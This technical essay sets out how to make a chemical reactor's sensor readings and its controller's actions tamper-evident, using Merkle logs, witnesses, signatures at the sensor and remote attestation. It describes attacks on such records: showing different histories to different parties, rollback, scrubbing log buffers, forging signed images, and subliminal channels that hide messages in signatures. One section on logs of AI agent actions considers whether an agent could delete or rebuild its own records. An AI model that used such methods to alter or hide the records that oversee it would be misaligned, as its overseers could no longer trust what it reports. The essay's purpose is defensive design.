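An inclusion proof shows that a record is in the log that a checkpoint summarises. Suppose an auditor has the checkpoint and record 5. The operator supplies three hashes: h₄, h₆₇ and h₀₁₂₃. The auditor hashes the record to get h₅ and then computes

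h₄₅ = H(h₄ ‖ h₅)

h₄₅₆₇ = H(h₄₅ ‖ h₆₇)

H(h₀₁₂₃ ‖ h₄₅₆₇)

The last value must equal root₈. If one digit of the record is wrong, the two will not match, and an operator could force a match with false hashes only by finding two inputs with the same hash. The auditor does not need to see the other seven records.

A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added entries since an earlier checkpoint. Say the auditor kept the checkpoint from when the log had six entries. Its root was

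root₆ = H(h₀₁₂₃ ‖ h₄₅)

The operator now supplies h₀₁₂₃, h₄₅ and h₆₇. The auditor recomputes root₆ from the first two, then computes H(h₀₁₂₃ ‖ H(h₄₅ ‖ h₆₇)) and compares it with root₈. Both results must match. If the operator had changed record 2 in the meantime, the old and new roots would require different values of h₀₁₂₃, so no single value could pass both checks.

An inclusion proof grows by one hash each time the log doubles in size. A year of readings at one per second makes 31,536,000 entries, a little under 2²⁵, so a proof needs at most 25 hashes, or 800 bytes, where the chain could need a gigabyte. A consistency proof needs at most one more hash. Crosby and Wallach report that their prototype used 3 KB of data to prove that an event was in a log of 80 million, compared with 800 MB for a chain. File formats add some overhead. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification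 for IoT Edge Environments* (Yağız, Horasan and Yurttakal, 2026) reports that a proof from a log of 10,000 sensor entries has 14 hashes, or 448 bytes, but takes up 1,006 bytes on average when stored.

The best-known use of these proofs is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the public-key certificates that identify websites. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, 2021) specifies both kinds of proof. These logs have run for years under heavy use, so most of the evidence on how such logs fail comes from them.

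### Two histories from one operator

Every Merkle proof is checked against a checkpoint, and so far only the operator signs checkpoints, so the operator can show different logs to different parties. Suppose the reactor's log has six entries when the contents start to warm unusually fast. The operator gives the plant's insurer a checkpoint for eight entries, the last two from the fast run. The operator gives the assessor who checks the warming rate a different eight-entry checkpoint, in which the last two readings come from a slower run. Both versions extend the same six entries, so both pass the consistency check, and every record in either version has a valid inclusion proof. The tree therefore can't expose the missing run, though sequence numbers signed by the chip would.

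The insurer and the assessor can discover the deception by comparing checkpoints. Two signed checkpoints with the same number of entries but different roots are evidence the operator cannot disown. If the numbers of entries differ, the insurer and the assessor can ask for a consistency proof between the checkpoints, which the operator won't be able to produce. Crosby and Wallach therefore require whoever submits an event to pass the resulting checkpoint to auditors immediately, and assume that at least one auditor is incorruptible. They also warn that an operator who knows nobody will check an entry can tamper with it freely.

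Relying on readers to exchange checkpoints has proved awkward. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) reports that Certificate Transparency called for these exchanges but left the mechanism to future work. Witnesses are more dependable. A witness is an independent party that remembers the last checkpoint it signed, asks for a consistency proof between that checkpoint and the new one, and countersigns only if the proof is valid. Readers then reject any checkpoint without enough countersignatures. A witness sees only hashes, so the plant does not have to reveal its readings.

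The number of signatures that readers require determines how many witnesses the operator must corrupt to get two conflicting checkpoints accepted. If there are n witnesses and readers require k signatures, the two checkpoints need 2k signatures between them, so at least 2k − n witnesses must sign both, which an honest witness never does. With five witnesses and three required signatures, the operator has to corrupt only one witness. With four required signatures, the operator has to corrupt three, but the log also stops producing acceptable checkpoints whenever two witnesses are offline.

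In 1991, Haber and Stornetta proposed a related scheme in which the hash of a document selects the k people who must sign it. If half of the potential signers are dishonest and k is 40, a forger has to try about a trillion versions of a document before one selects only accomplices. Even if 90% are dishonest, a k of about 260 gives the same protection. This works for a service with thousands of customers, but a chemical plant is more likely to have a handful of witnesses, such as its regulator, its insurer and the manufacturer of the reactor.

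Checkpoints can also go onto a public blockchain. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) measured a cost of $2.30 per 100,000 events with one checkpoint per 100 events. At that price, the reactor's readings would cost about $725 a year. They consider a blockchain worthwhile mainly when the parties to a dispute have not agreed on a neutral intermediary beforehand. A plant and its regulator can agree on witnesses in advance, so they probably don't need a blockchain.

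Neither method protects records written after the latest checkpoint. If the witnesses sign once a day, the operator has up to a day to rewrite the newest records. Signing once a minute reduces that to a minute.

### What a valid log leaves out

A log can pass every check and still lack the entry that matters, because the system never recorded it. Gandhi, Banerjee and colleagues examined recently proposed systems for recording what happens on a computer under attack, and found that they log nothing for the vast majority of attack events. One reason is overload. In *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025) tested loggers under heavy load. Existing ones lost between 31% and 98% of the data, while the researchers' own system lost almost nothing.

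Omissions are easier to spot at the reactor, where a reading arrives every second and a full day should have 86,400. It is harder to establish what happened during a gap. If two minutes of readings are missing and the temperature rose by 6 °C in that time, the average was 3 °C per minute, but the contents may have warmed at 4 °C per minute for part of the gap. The engineers would have to treat the gap as a possible breach of their estimate or find another instrument that covered it.

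No log can detect that an entry was false when it was written. Crosby and Wallach note that a malicious client can insert garbage, which the log will then preserve. It would also preserve the low readings from a thermocouple cooled by a fan.

Entries missing from the end of a log are harder to notice. If an operator removes the last two of eight entries, the remaining six form a valid log, and the old checkpoint for six entries still has a valid signature. To detect the loss, a reader must already hold a later checkpoint or know how many entries to expect. Zhao and colleagues describe a version of this problem in an earlier system that stored its authentication tags unencrypted next to the entries, so an intruder could delete recent entries and put back an older tag. They encrypt the tags to prevent this. Schneier and Kelsey have the machine write a special closing entry when it finishes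 a log, so that a log without one looks suspicious. The reactor's log never closes, so its checkpoints should contain the time, and readers should reject a checkpoint that is more than a minute or two old.

Someone can also alter an event before it reaches the log. On Linux, the operating system holds each event in a buffer before writing it to the log, for 25 to 250 milliseconds according to *Logging to the Danger Zone* (Paccagnella, Liao and colleagues, 2020). Designers of secure logging systems had assumed that an event enters the protected log the moment it happens. The paper demonstrates an attack in which an intruder who has just gained full control removes the traces of the break-in from the buffer. The log never receives them, so all its later proofs are valid.

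The remedy, KennyLoggings, adds an authentication tag to each event before it enters the buffer. This takes about 340 nanoseconds per event and slowed programs that generate many log entries by 8% to 11%. It relies on the assumption that an intruder can't gain full control of the machine until at least a moment after the first recorded step of the attack.

Even a tagged event can disappear if the power fails before the disk has stored it. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) describes a system that records decisions about requests to an AI model and issues a signed receipt for each. Making each receipt wait for the disk raised the median delay from 0.14 to 16 milliseconds and cut the rate from about 27,000 requests a second to about 240.

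That might be too slow for a busy AI service, but the reactor produces only one reading a second, which leaves plenty of time. The plant can therefore require the proof verifier to accept a reading only with a receipt showing that the log has stored it. The path from the thermocouple to the log would remain unprotected, which is a reason to sign each reading as close to the sensor as possible.

### Logs that fail by accident

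On 30 June 2021, a monitoring program called Cert Spotter downloaded the first 65,569,149 entries of a Certificate Transparency log called Yeti 2022 and computed a root that did not match the one the log's operator had signed. According to agwa.name's *How CT Logs Fail*, the mismatch came from a single entry, 65,562,066. Its hash in the tree differed from the correct hash by one bit, most likely because of a hardware error such as a cosmic ray striking a memory chip.

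Nobody could repair the log because the operator had already signed checkpoints that included the wrong hash. Making the entry match them would have required finding a certificate with exactly that hash, which is practically impossible. Every checkpoint from that entry onwards was therefore permanently inconsistent with the log's contents. Something similar happened in May 2023, when DigiCert (2023) retired its Nessie2024 log because of one flipped bit in entry 65,051,339.

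The design worked in both cases, since outsiders found a one-bit error among 65 million entries. But it could not show whether the cause was an accident or an attack. Ayer, in *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, counts 23 failures between 2016 and 2025, 16 of them fatal to the log. He attributes two to cosmic rays and only one to a security compromise. Six came from accepting entries first and merging them into the tree later, and six from an unsuitable storage design. In the most common type of failure, a log's operator signed a promise to include a certificate and then did not include it.

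These numbers come from logs run by specialists, and a plant's own log could do worse. It would be sensible to decide in advance how to handle an eventual mismatch. The plant could keep two copies of the log on separate machines and compare their roots before signing, so that a flipped bit in one copy does no lasting damage. If the operator publishes a bad checkpoint anyway, it can close the log, start a new one and rely on the old entries only up to the last matching checkpoint. Until someone finds the cause, the engineers should not use later records to estimate the warming rate.

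### Restoring an old copy

Schneier and Kelsey's scheme depends on erasing old keys. If someone saves a copy of a logging device's storage at nine in the morning and restores it at five, the device has its nine o'clock key again and could authenticate every record in a second version of the day's log. Beshane's system has the same weakness, and he says that it does not defend against someone restoring an older valid copy.

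Device makers try to prevent anyone from replacing saved data with an older copy by using a monotonic counter, a number in hardware that can only go up. The device raises the counter whenever it saves its state, and stores the new number with the data. When it restarts, it rejects the data if the stored number is lower than the counter.

*Hello Again* (Werling, Prein and colleagues, 2026) is the first public security analysis of the replay-protected counters in ordinary PCs. The counters' central guarantee is that a device will not accept an old copy of its stored state. With physical access, the researchers broke that guarantee on laptops with AMD and Intel processors, restoring old state that included the count of wrong PIN entries. Two AMD desktops without the counters appeared to have no rollback protection. The researchers informed the chip makers, the standards body and Microsoft. None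 had committed to fixing the underlying flaws, although Microsoft raised its recommended minimum PIN length.

A safety certificate should therefore not rely on such a counter alone to protect against someone who can open the device. The counters protect data in storage but do not guard against stale data in a running processor's memory. Witnesses offer better protection because they keep their own record of the log elsewhere. If a witness has signed a checkpoint for 61,200 entries, a device restored to its nine o'clock state cannot get the witness to sign a different version of those entries. Records made since the last checkpoint are still at risk.

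### Records of what an AI agent did

The condition for heating the reactor now includes f, the fan's highest recent setting. The evidence for the controller's safety therefore includes its own actions, which the log has to record correctly. Several systems published in 2026 use the same chains and trees to make tamper-evident records of what AI agents do.

NovaFabric, by Seyedkazemi Ardebili, seals the record of an agent's whole run with a signature, a timestamp and an entry in a Merkle tree log. Beshane's RuntimeGuard-AI V2 issues the signed receipts described above. The Agent Flight Recorder of Bindschaedler and colleagues records each action and its approval. PunkGo, from Zhang's (2026) *Right to History*, is meant for agents on personal computers and sends every action through a small recording program. Kao's (2026) *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows*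 proposes a record of fixed size for settings such as clinical trials. These five designs differ considerably in which components must be trusted.

| System | What it trusts | What can still go wrong | Who could expose two histories |
|---|---|---|---|
| NovaFabric, by Seyedkazemi Ardebili | The recording software, the holder of the signing key, the timestamp service, the log operator and its witnesses | The key holder can sign a false record; events may go missing under load | Witnesses |
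| RuntimeGuard-AI V2, by Beshane | The running program, its policy file, the storage and the keys | Someone can restore an old copy or replace the program | Nobody, unless users compare receipts |
| Agent Flight Recorder, by Bindschaedler and colleagues | The recorder until a break-in, and the public blockchain | Actions may never reach the recorder | Anyone who reads the blockchain |
| PunkGo, by Zhang | The recording program, the processor and the storage | Anyone with full control of the computer can rebuild the log | Nobody yet |
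| Fixed-size records, by Kao | The signing key and an outside store for hashes | The signer can sign false records | Depends on the outside store |

For the reactor, the most important question is whether the agent can tamper with the log. Zhang designed PunkGo around this question, assuming that the agent may do anything and giving it no way to change past entries through the recording program. This would address the worry about A8, that the controller might delete records, as long as the controller lacks administrator rights. It would not satisfy a regulator who suspects the plant, because the plant owns the computer and can rebuild the tree.

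Seyedkazemi Ardebili lists the parts his system, NovaFabric, has to trust before he claims any guarantee, and points out that no later check can detect a false record signed by someone with the right key. NovaFabric detected all three types of tampering that he tested. It also recorded every expected call to a model, but on average captured only about 65% of the evidence that the test scenarios called for, because it does not yet cover some types of event. If recording cannot keep up, NovaFabric drops or summarises events so that the agent never has to wait. For a safety certificate, it makes more sense to put recording first and keep the heater off until the log has stored the reading and the fan setting.

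Kao proves a property called "non-equivocation", which rules out two different sequences of records that end in the same hash. Despite its name, the property does not prevent an operator from showing two people different histories, because those histories would have different final hashes. Kao leaves detecting this to whatever outside store holds the hashes, and treats that store as a black box.

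### When the cryptography ages

A reactor may run for thirty years, and the estimate of its warming rate in the final year may still use records from the first. The signatures on those records may not stay secure that long. An RSA signature is secure only while nobody can factor the number in its public key. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (PostQuantum.com, 2026) reports that Stephen Weis of Anthropic used Claude to factor RSA-896, an 896-bit challenge number, in September 2026. Weis said that many organisations with large collections of graphics processors could now break 1024-bit keys, so an old signing chip with a key of that size no longer gives much protection against a well-equipped forger.

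The replacements are changing too. In November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for certain problems on structured lattices, the mathematics behind the US signature standard ML-DSA. In *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography*, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (2026) found that the algorithm does not break ML-DSA but expected the attack to improve. On 3 December the US standards agency NIST said it remained confident in its standards.

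Old records can remain reliable after the signatures on them are no longer secure. Haber and Stornetta observed that their chain establishes a document's date even without signatures, because the chain depends only on the hash function. If the root of the reactor's log was published in a newspaper in 2026, someone who works out the chip's private key in 2036 can sign a new reading and date it 2026, but cannot insert it into the 2026 log.

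Bayer and colleagues described a way to renew signatures and timestamps before the cryptography behind them fails. While a signature scheme is still sound, the owner timestamps the document together with its signature. If the scheme later fails, the timestamp shows that the signature dates from a time when only the legitimate signer could have made it. The owner can renew the timestamp in the same way, using a better hash function before the old one fails.

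Renewing a timestamp has to cover the document as well as the old timestamp. Haber and Stornetta's 1991 paper suggested renewing only the timestamp, and the later paper corrects the mistake. If someone learns to find two documents with the same hash, an old timestamp fits both, and a new stamp on the old one doesn't show which document was the original. The reactor plant therefore has to hash all the original records and their signatures again with the new function, instead of just putting last year's root into a new log.

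The renewal also has to happen before the old method fails, and the plant may not know when that will be. Officials may withhold the details of a weakness, as they did in December 2026, and an attacker would be even less likely to announce one. Renewing on a fixed date every few years is therefore safer than waiting for news. Crosby and Wallach reached 10,500 events a second in 2009 with the signing done elsewhere, and at that rate renewing a year of readings would take about 50 minutes.

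## Signing readings at the sensor

A log preserves whatever reaches it, so a reading also needs protection on the way there. At the reactor, a chip signs each temperature before the gateway forwards it. The engineers have to decide where on the path to put the chip and what it should sign.

### Where to put the signature

A signature protects a reading only from the moment of signing. The reactor's engineers could sign in any of five places.

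| Place of signing | What can still falsify the reading without spoiling the signature |
|---|---|
| Gateway | The gateway and everything before it |
| Separate chip after the microcontroller (the present design) | The microcontroller's program, its connection to the chip, the converter, the amplifier and the wiring |
| Inside the microcontroller | Its program, the converter, the amplifier and the wiring |
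| Inside the converter | The amplifier, its terminals and the wiring |
| Inside the sensing element | Conditions around the element, such as the draught from the fan |

Signing earlier leaves fewer parts to trust, but the converter has only a voltage to sign, not a temperature. A computer further along has to calculate the temperature, using the voltage and the temperature of the amplifier's terminals, which comes from the second sensor. If the terminals are at 25 °C and the thermocouple produces 4.305 millivolts, then at 0.041 millivolts per degree the junction is 105 °C hotter than the terminals, or 130 °C. Someone who can change the terminal temperature from 25 °C to 15 °C lowers the result to 120 °C while the signature on the voltage stays valid. The chip should therefore sign both the voltage and the terminal temperature.

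Apple (2026) introduced a mode on the iPhone 18 Pro in which the image sensor signs the pixels immediately after capture. Earlier systems sign the finished picture, which Apple points out lets an attacker inject false pixels into the connection from the sensor, or take over the operating system and alter the image before signing. Raw pixels don't make a viewable picture, so the phone uploads them to Apple's servers, which process them with software that outside experts can examine. The phone's security processor signs the few values that come from outside the sensor, such as the focal length.

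Apple's signing service then signs the final image, according to the passages quoted by Tsai (2026) in *Apple Reference Image*, so anyone who checks the image relies on that service as well as on the sensor. A regulator can avoid this dependence at the reactor because the raw readings take up little space. The log can keep the signed voltages, and anyone can repeat the conversion to degrees.

Even a signature made inside an image sensor covers only the light that reached the sensor. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports developers' objection that someone could use the phone to photograph a screen. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* adds a check that the subject was three-dimensional and not a flat image on a display. A fan blowing on the thermocouple creates the same problem, which remains wherever the reading is signed.

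### What the chip should sign

Simmons writes in *A Natural Taxonomy for Digital Information Authentication Schemes* that authentication aims to identify the source of a message and to establish that nobody has since altered, repeated or delayed it. A signature on the temperature alone achieves only part of this. The reactor's signed message needs six items, and leaving out any one of them allows a different attack.

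| Item | What someone can do if the signed message lacks it |
|---|---|
| Value | Change 140 °C to 120 °C. The check passes, and the contents may reach 155 °C. |
| Device and input | Pass off the cooling jacket's 60 °C as the temperature of the contents. |
| Time or challenge | Deliver a five-minute-old reading of 130 °C as new. The contents may reach 162 °C. |
| Sequence number | Delete the records of the fastest runs, so that the engineers underestimate the warming rate. |
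| Calibration | Restore an old correction that makes readings 5 °C too low. The contents may reach 155 °C. |
| Mode | Switch the instrument to a test mode that outputs a constant 100 °C. |

If one chip signs readings from both the vessel and the cooling jacket, its key identifies the chip but not the thermocouple that took the reading, so the signed message also has to name the input.

For live readings, a challenge works better than a timestamp. The proof verifier's computer sends the chip a long random number, and the chip includes it in the signed message. If the answer arrives one second later, the chip must have signed it within that second. The computer measures the interval on its own clock, which therefore no longer has to agree with the chip's clock (assumption A5). A one-second delay adds only 0.05 °C to the bound.

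Stored records still need a timestamp, because someone who reads them a year later did not send the challenge and cannot use it to date them. Apple obtains one timestamp from its own service before the photograph and another afterwards, and guarantees that the photograph was taken between the two. The phone renews the earlier timestamp every 15 minutes on average. This is precise enough for most news photographs, but it would restrict when a reactor's heater could run. If a reading might be 15 minutes old, the condition becomes R + 2 + 3 × (15 + 5) < 150, so the heater could run only below 88 °C.

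Sequence numbers matter more when a sensor sends readings in response to challenges. If a sensor reports every second, a reader can find missing records by counting. But if the proof verifier requests readings at irregular times, the reader needs a number in each record to tell whether any are missing. The counter must also keep its value through a power cut. If it restarts at zero, two records can have the same number, and an operator could keep whichever is more convenient.

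### A camera that signed another camera's picture

The mode is probably the easiest item to forget, and a case from September 2025 shows what can happen when it is forgotten. On 27 August, Nikon had released software for its Z6 III camera that added signatures following C2PA, an industry standard for recording where a picture came from and how people edited it. Adam Horshack, a photographer, had two of these cameras and turned on signing in only one.

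PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* describes Horshack's test. He photographed a graphic that read "Hacked by Horshack!" with the camera that did not sign images, then moved its memory card to the signing camera. The signing camera's multiple-exposure mode can combine a new photograph with one already on the card. Horshack selected the picture from the first camera and took the second exposure with the lens cap on. The resulting image contained nothing visible that the signing camera had captured, but the camera signed it and an online checking tool accepted it.

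He later got the camera to sign an image that no camera had taken. He generated a picture of a pug flying an aeroplane, converted it to Nikon's raw format and loaded it in the same way. In both cases, the signing code accepted a file from the card as though it had come from the sensor, so he did not have to break the cryptography.

The reactor's microcontroller could have the same flaw. Suppose it signs the average of the last ten readings and, after a restart, fills in any missing ones from a memory card. Someone could put ten low readings on the card, restart the microcontroller and receive a valid signature on their average. The engineers can prevent this by having the chip sign only numbers that have just come from the converter. PetaPixel similarly suggested that the camera refuse to sign multiple exposures or refuse to use unsigned pictures in them.

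Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September, suspended the service and later revoked all the certificates it had issued. Some verification sites still accepted the forged images. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* explains that the tools could check whether an issuer had revoked a certificate but did not do so by default. When Horshack forced the check, his images failed. heise online's *Photo news* adds that Nikon switched off its own verification entirely, and that C2PA probably had no plan for a global recall of certificates.

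Even after Nikon suspended the service, a camera could keep signing photos until its owner connected it to Nikon's cloud service, which removed its certificate. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026) reports that the authenticity service was still disabled on 25 August 2026, almost a year after the suspension.

### Installing, storing and revoking keys

A key certificate for the reactor's chip is only as reliable as the issuer's check that the key belongs to that chip. Omura, in *Novel Applications of Cryptography in Digital Communications*, assumes that this identity check takes place without fraud. At the reactor, an inspector should do the check on site. The chip should generate its own key pair so that no person handles the private key. The inspector can then read out the public key, check the serial number, trace the wire to the vessel and sign a key certificate naming the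 chip and the thermocouple. If a fitter later moves the wire, the certificate is wrong even though the key is still secret.

Keys that people carry from place to place are easier to steal. In 1990 Omura said the best attack on courier-delivered keys was the "key purchase" attack, which means paying someone for the key. If a chip generates its key internally and has no command for releasing it, no courier ever has the key to sell. The chip must still resist someone who opens it or measures its power use, and it must not sign data from just anyone who can connect to it (A6).

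The Nikon case also shows why the computer that checks readings has to enforce revocation. Nobody can count on erasing the key in a stolen chip, because the thief need never connect it to anything. The proof verifier's computer should get a signed list of revoked keys and reject any reading signed with one of them. The gateway could withhold the latest list, so each list needs a date, and the computer should reject all readings if its newest list is more than, say, an hour old. The disadvantage is that a long network failure will turn off the heater.

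Whoever revokes a key must also decide what to do with the records it signed. Nikon invalidated the credentials on every picture signed before the suspension, including the genuine ones. Apple's system can revoke a single photograph or everything from one sensor. The reactor's log lets engineers separate records by date. If a thief copied the key on 1 March and the plant found out on 1 June, the engineers can still trust records covered by witnessed checkpoints from before 1 March, but they would need other evidence for the three months in between. If they can't establish when the theft happened, they may have to stop relying on many more records.

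### Seismic stations in a distrusted country

The problem of trusting an instrument kept by a suspect is much older than these cameras. During the Cold War, negotiators considered a complete ban on nuclear tests, which would have required seismic stations inside the countries under suspicion. The monitoring country wanted to be sure that the host had not altered the data, and the host wanted to be sure that the station sent only seismic data. Gustavus Simmons worked on this problem at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. He developed authentication protocols critical to maintaining arms treaties, according to Sandia Lab News' *Gus Simmons* (2024).

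Ordinary encryption would protect the data from the host, but it would also prevent the host from seeing what was leaving the country. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) describes a solution that provides authentication without secrecy. The station adds an agreed pattern to each message and encrypts the result. In the paper's example, a 48-bit message is followed by 16 zeros. The monitor decrypts what arrives and accepts it only if it ends in the 16 zeros. A host without the encryption key has to guess, and a guess succeeds about once in 65,536 attempts.

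The host also needs to read the messages. If the same key encrypts and decrypts, the host can't have it in advance, because the host could then forge messages. The station has to reveal each key after sending the message, and until then the host must trust that the message contains nothing improper. If one key encrypts and another decrypts, the host can have the decryption key from the start and read every message before forwarding it, but still can't forge one. This is essentially a digital signature. A chemical company might likewise want proof that a regulator's chip reports temperatures and no trade secrets.

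Simmons then found a way to cheat the host. Many signature schemes use a fresh random number for each signature, so one message has many valid signatures, and the choice among them can carry a hidden message. In the scheme devised by ElGamal, everyone knows a prime p and a base g. The signer has a private key s, picks a random number k for the message m, calculates x = gᵏ mod p and finds the number y that satisfies

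m = s·x + k·y mod (p − 1)

The signature is the pair (x, y). A dishonest signer can use a secret message as k. An accomplice who knows s can then recover it from

k = (m − s·x) / y mod (p − 1)

provided that the division is possible. The host sees a valid signature on exactly the message it expected. The hidden message can be as long as the open one. A plant that worries about this could insist on a signature scheme in which each message has only one valid signature, which leaves the signer no choice to exploit.

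In 1988 Simmons announced a complete technical solution in *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*. The solution links two or more authentication channels, so each party has to trust only the part it contributed. At the reactor, the regulator, the insurer and the plant could each supply a signing chip. A record would need all three signatures, so a forger would need all three keys. If the plant published its own key and claimed that anybody could have forged the records, the other two signatures would still be valid. Outsiders such as arbitrators could also check the records, and nobody would have to keep any data secret.

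The 1988 paper assumes that a suitable data acquisition system exists and that deception can come only from forging, modifying or resending the data. For the reactor, this would mean taking A1 to A4 for granted. Three chips that all receive a false 120 °C from the same converter will produce three valid signatures. The solution was complete only for the part of the path after the instrument. According to John's post *nuclear arming codes* on a cryptography mailing list, the stations did have some physical protection, in the form of checks that nobody had tampered with the sensor packages.

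Later advice paid more attention to the equipment. In August 1996, as countries were completing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, Draelos's *Initial CTBT international monitoring system security findings and recommendations* proposed tamper protection for the sensors, public-key authentication for their data, and authentication of the commands sent to the stations. Commands need authentication at the reactor too, where an unsigned one could change the calibration or turn on the test mode. Draelos also proposed that each station keep its own data for a short time and limit its network services, and that trust in key management be split among several parties. He noted that the participants had not yet agreed on what threats the system faced or whom to trust.

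Another Sandia report from 1996, *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, recommends public-key methods for any treaty with many members, and authentication at every critical station. Arms control has since adopted a wider meaning of "authentication". Tolk's *Authentication in Arms Control* (2015) uses the term for assurance that the data came from the equipment in the right period and that nobody altered them afterwards, and also for confidence that the equipment reports accurately.

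### Tying a reading to the code that took it

A signed answer to a challenge shows when the chip signed, but the sensor may have taken the reading much earlier. Malware on the microcontroller could save a reading of 120 °C from the morning and pass it to the chip whenever a challenge arrives. Checking the microcontroller's memory for the right program would not necessarily help, because the program might be there without running, or the malware might have put it back just before the check.

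De Oliveira Nunes, Eldefrawy and colleagues (2019), in *A Verified Architecture for Proofs of Execution on Remote Devices*, designed extra hardware for small, cheap microcontrollers that ties a reading to the program that produced it. They first called the design VAPE, but it became known as APEX in 2020. It uses a form of remote attestation in which the device shares a secret key with the appraiser, the party that judges its evidence. A reading involves four steps:

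1. The appraiser sends a random challenge and specifies which program to run and where to store its output.
2. The device writes the challenge to memory and runs the program. The extra hardware sets a one-bit flag to 1 at the first instruction.
3. Code in read-only memory computes a MAC over the program, its output, the challenge and the flag.
4. The appraiser computes the MAC that a successful run would have produced, and accepts the output only if the two match.

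No software can write to the flag. The hardware clears it if anything interrupts the program or changes the code, the output or the challenge before the device has computed the MAC. Malware therefore can't run the program in the morning and use the result to answer a challenge at noon, because writing the noon challenge to memory clears the flag. The only way to set it again is to run the program from the beginning.

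De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues proved that the hardware design has the required properties, using automated checks that took about three minutes. They built it into an MSP430, a common low-power microcontroller. APEX needs about 12% more logic and 2% more registers than the attestation design it extends. Computing the MAC takes up to 900 milliseconds for 8 kB of program and output, which would use most of the second between the reactor's readings. The time is proportional to the size, so a 1 kB program should take a little over 100 milliseconds.

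They demonstrated APEX on a fire sensor that measures temperature and humidity. They added or changed only about 30 lines of its program, and they describe the result as a sensor that "cannot lie". That claim excludes physical attacks, such as inducing faults in the chip or extracting its secret key, and assumes that the processor works as specified. They also make the appraiser responsible for bugs in the program. *Tiny-CFA* (2020) states that APEX by default does not protect against attacks that exploit such bugs to change the order in which a program's instructions run.

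At the reactor, APEX would replace much of assumption A4 with narrower assumptions about the processor and the program. The program would certainly have read the input connected to the converter, but the voltage at that input could still be wrong. The shared key would also let the regulator forge readings, so the plant might reasonably want a chip to add a digital signature.

*IoT Notary* (Panwar, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that rests on almost the opposite assumptions. The team built it for the University of California, Irvine, where an experimental service used records of which devices had connected to which wireless access points. Users wanted to know whether the service was keeping data about them in violation of its published rules. IoT Notary seals the records inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a processor feature that isolates a program from the machine's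 operator. Users can then check that the service has not added, changed or deleted any records. The sealed records take up 21% more space than ordinary ones.

Panwar and colleagues assume that nobody can tamper with the sensors or imitate them. They also assume that the sensors are too weak to produce verifiable logs, so protection begins at the server. This makes sense at Irvine, where the university's IT department runs the access points and the suspect is the service that receives the data. At the reactor, the plant owns the thermocouple and may also be the suspect. Anyone basing a certificate on IoT Notary's design would have to justify the assumption that the sensors are tamper-proof, which its designers had little reason to question.

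### The wire between sensor and signer

A wire carrying an unprotected voltage usually connects the part that senses to the chip that signs. Lorenz, Thamsen and colleagues (2020), in *Fingerprinting Analog IoT Sensors for Secret-Free Authentication*, call this gap, and the chance it gives an attacker to intercept the signal, "sensor-crypto separation". Apple closes the gap by putting the signing circuit in the image sensor. Other researchers have combined light and pressure sensors with circuits whose tiny manufacturing differences act as an identity. All of these approaches need special parts. For a thermocouple, heat is also a problem, because none of the four temperature-sensing chips that Lorenz and colleagues tested is rated above 150 °C, the limit for the reactor's contents. The engineers can shorten the wire by mounting the electronics just outside the vessel, but they probably can't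 eliminate it.

Lorenz and colleagues propose detecting a substituted sensor by its electrical behaviour. Before installation, an engineer applies an alternating voltage to the sensor's supply at 1,000 frequencies, from 1 kHz to 1 MHz, and stores the strength of the output at each. Later, the device repeats the test at ten of those frequencies and sends the results. If they differ from the stored values by more than a threshold, someone may have replaced the sensor. The method needs no secret key in the sensor and works with ordinary parts.

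They tried it on four models of temperature sensor, with 1,000 comparisons for each figure.

| Model | Correct sensor rejected | Another sensor of the same model accepted |
|---|---|---|
| TMP36 | 6.5% | 1.7% |
| MCP9700 | 2.2% | 29.9% |
| LM61 | 1.3% | 0% |
| LMT85 | 1.5% | 94.3% |

The test never confused one sensor model with another. Its ability to distinguish two sensors of the same model varied greatly by model, and with these settings it was almost useless for the LMT85. Lorenz and colleagues suggest choosing frequencies at which individual sensors differ more.

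The correct sensor failed its test 2.9% of the time on average, which would mean about 250 false alarms a year with hourly tests. Lorenz and colleagues calculate that repeating a failed test would reduce the rate to 0.084%, or about seven a year, if the two failures are independent. But the researchers suspect that small changes in temperature cause the failures, and the temperature will hardly have changed a few seconds later, so the second test may fail too. The temperature in their experiments varied by only about half a degree. A sensor on a reactor might go from 20 to 140 °C in a single run, so engineers would need stored values for the whole range.

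They would also have to adapt the method, because a thermocouple has no power supply to which they could apply the test voltage. A patient attacker could get around it. A contractor with an hour beside the vessel might measure the same 1,000 responses and build a circuit that reproduces them, or could leave the genuine sensor in place and add a switch that connects it during tests and a false voltage the rest of the time. The fingerprint is more useful against a careless replacement or a cheap counterfeit, if the engineers have first measured how often their own model of sensor passes for another.

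## Attesting the device that measures and signs

The signature on a reactor reading shows which chip signed it, but not which program supplied the number. The microcontroller converts voltages to degrees before the chip signs, so anyone who replaces its program can subtract 20 °C from every reading and all the signatures will still be valid. Assumption A4 rules this out, and remote attestation, the device's signed report on its own software, can provide evidence for the assumption. Attestation can also cover the computer that runs the proof verifier (A9).

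### The parties to an attestation

Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues define the roles in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), where they call the appraiser the "verifier".

| Role | Job | At the reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about its own software | The microcontroller and its signing chip |
| Appraiser | Judges the evidence | A server that the regulator runs |
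| Relying party | Acts on the appraiser's verdict | The computer that runs the proof verifier |
| Endorser | Vouches for the attester's hardware | The chip's manufacturer |
| Reference-value provider | Supplies the hashes of acceptable software | The company that wrote the microcontroller's program |

One organisation can play several roles, but if the plant both ran the appraiser and supplied the list of acceptable hashes, it could approve any program. The regulator should therefore control at least the appraiser.

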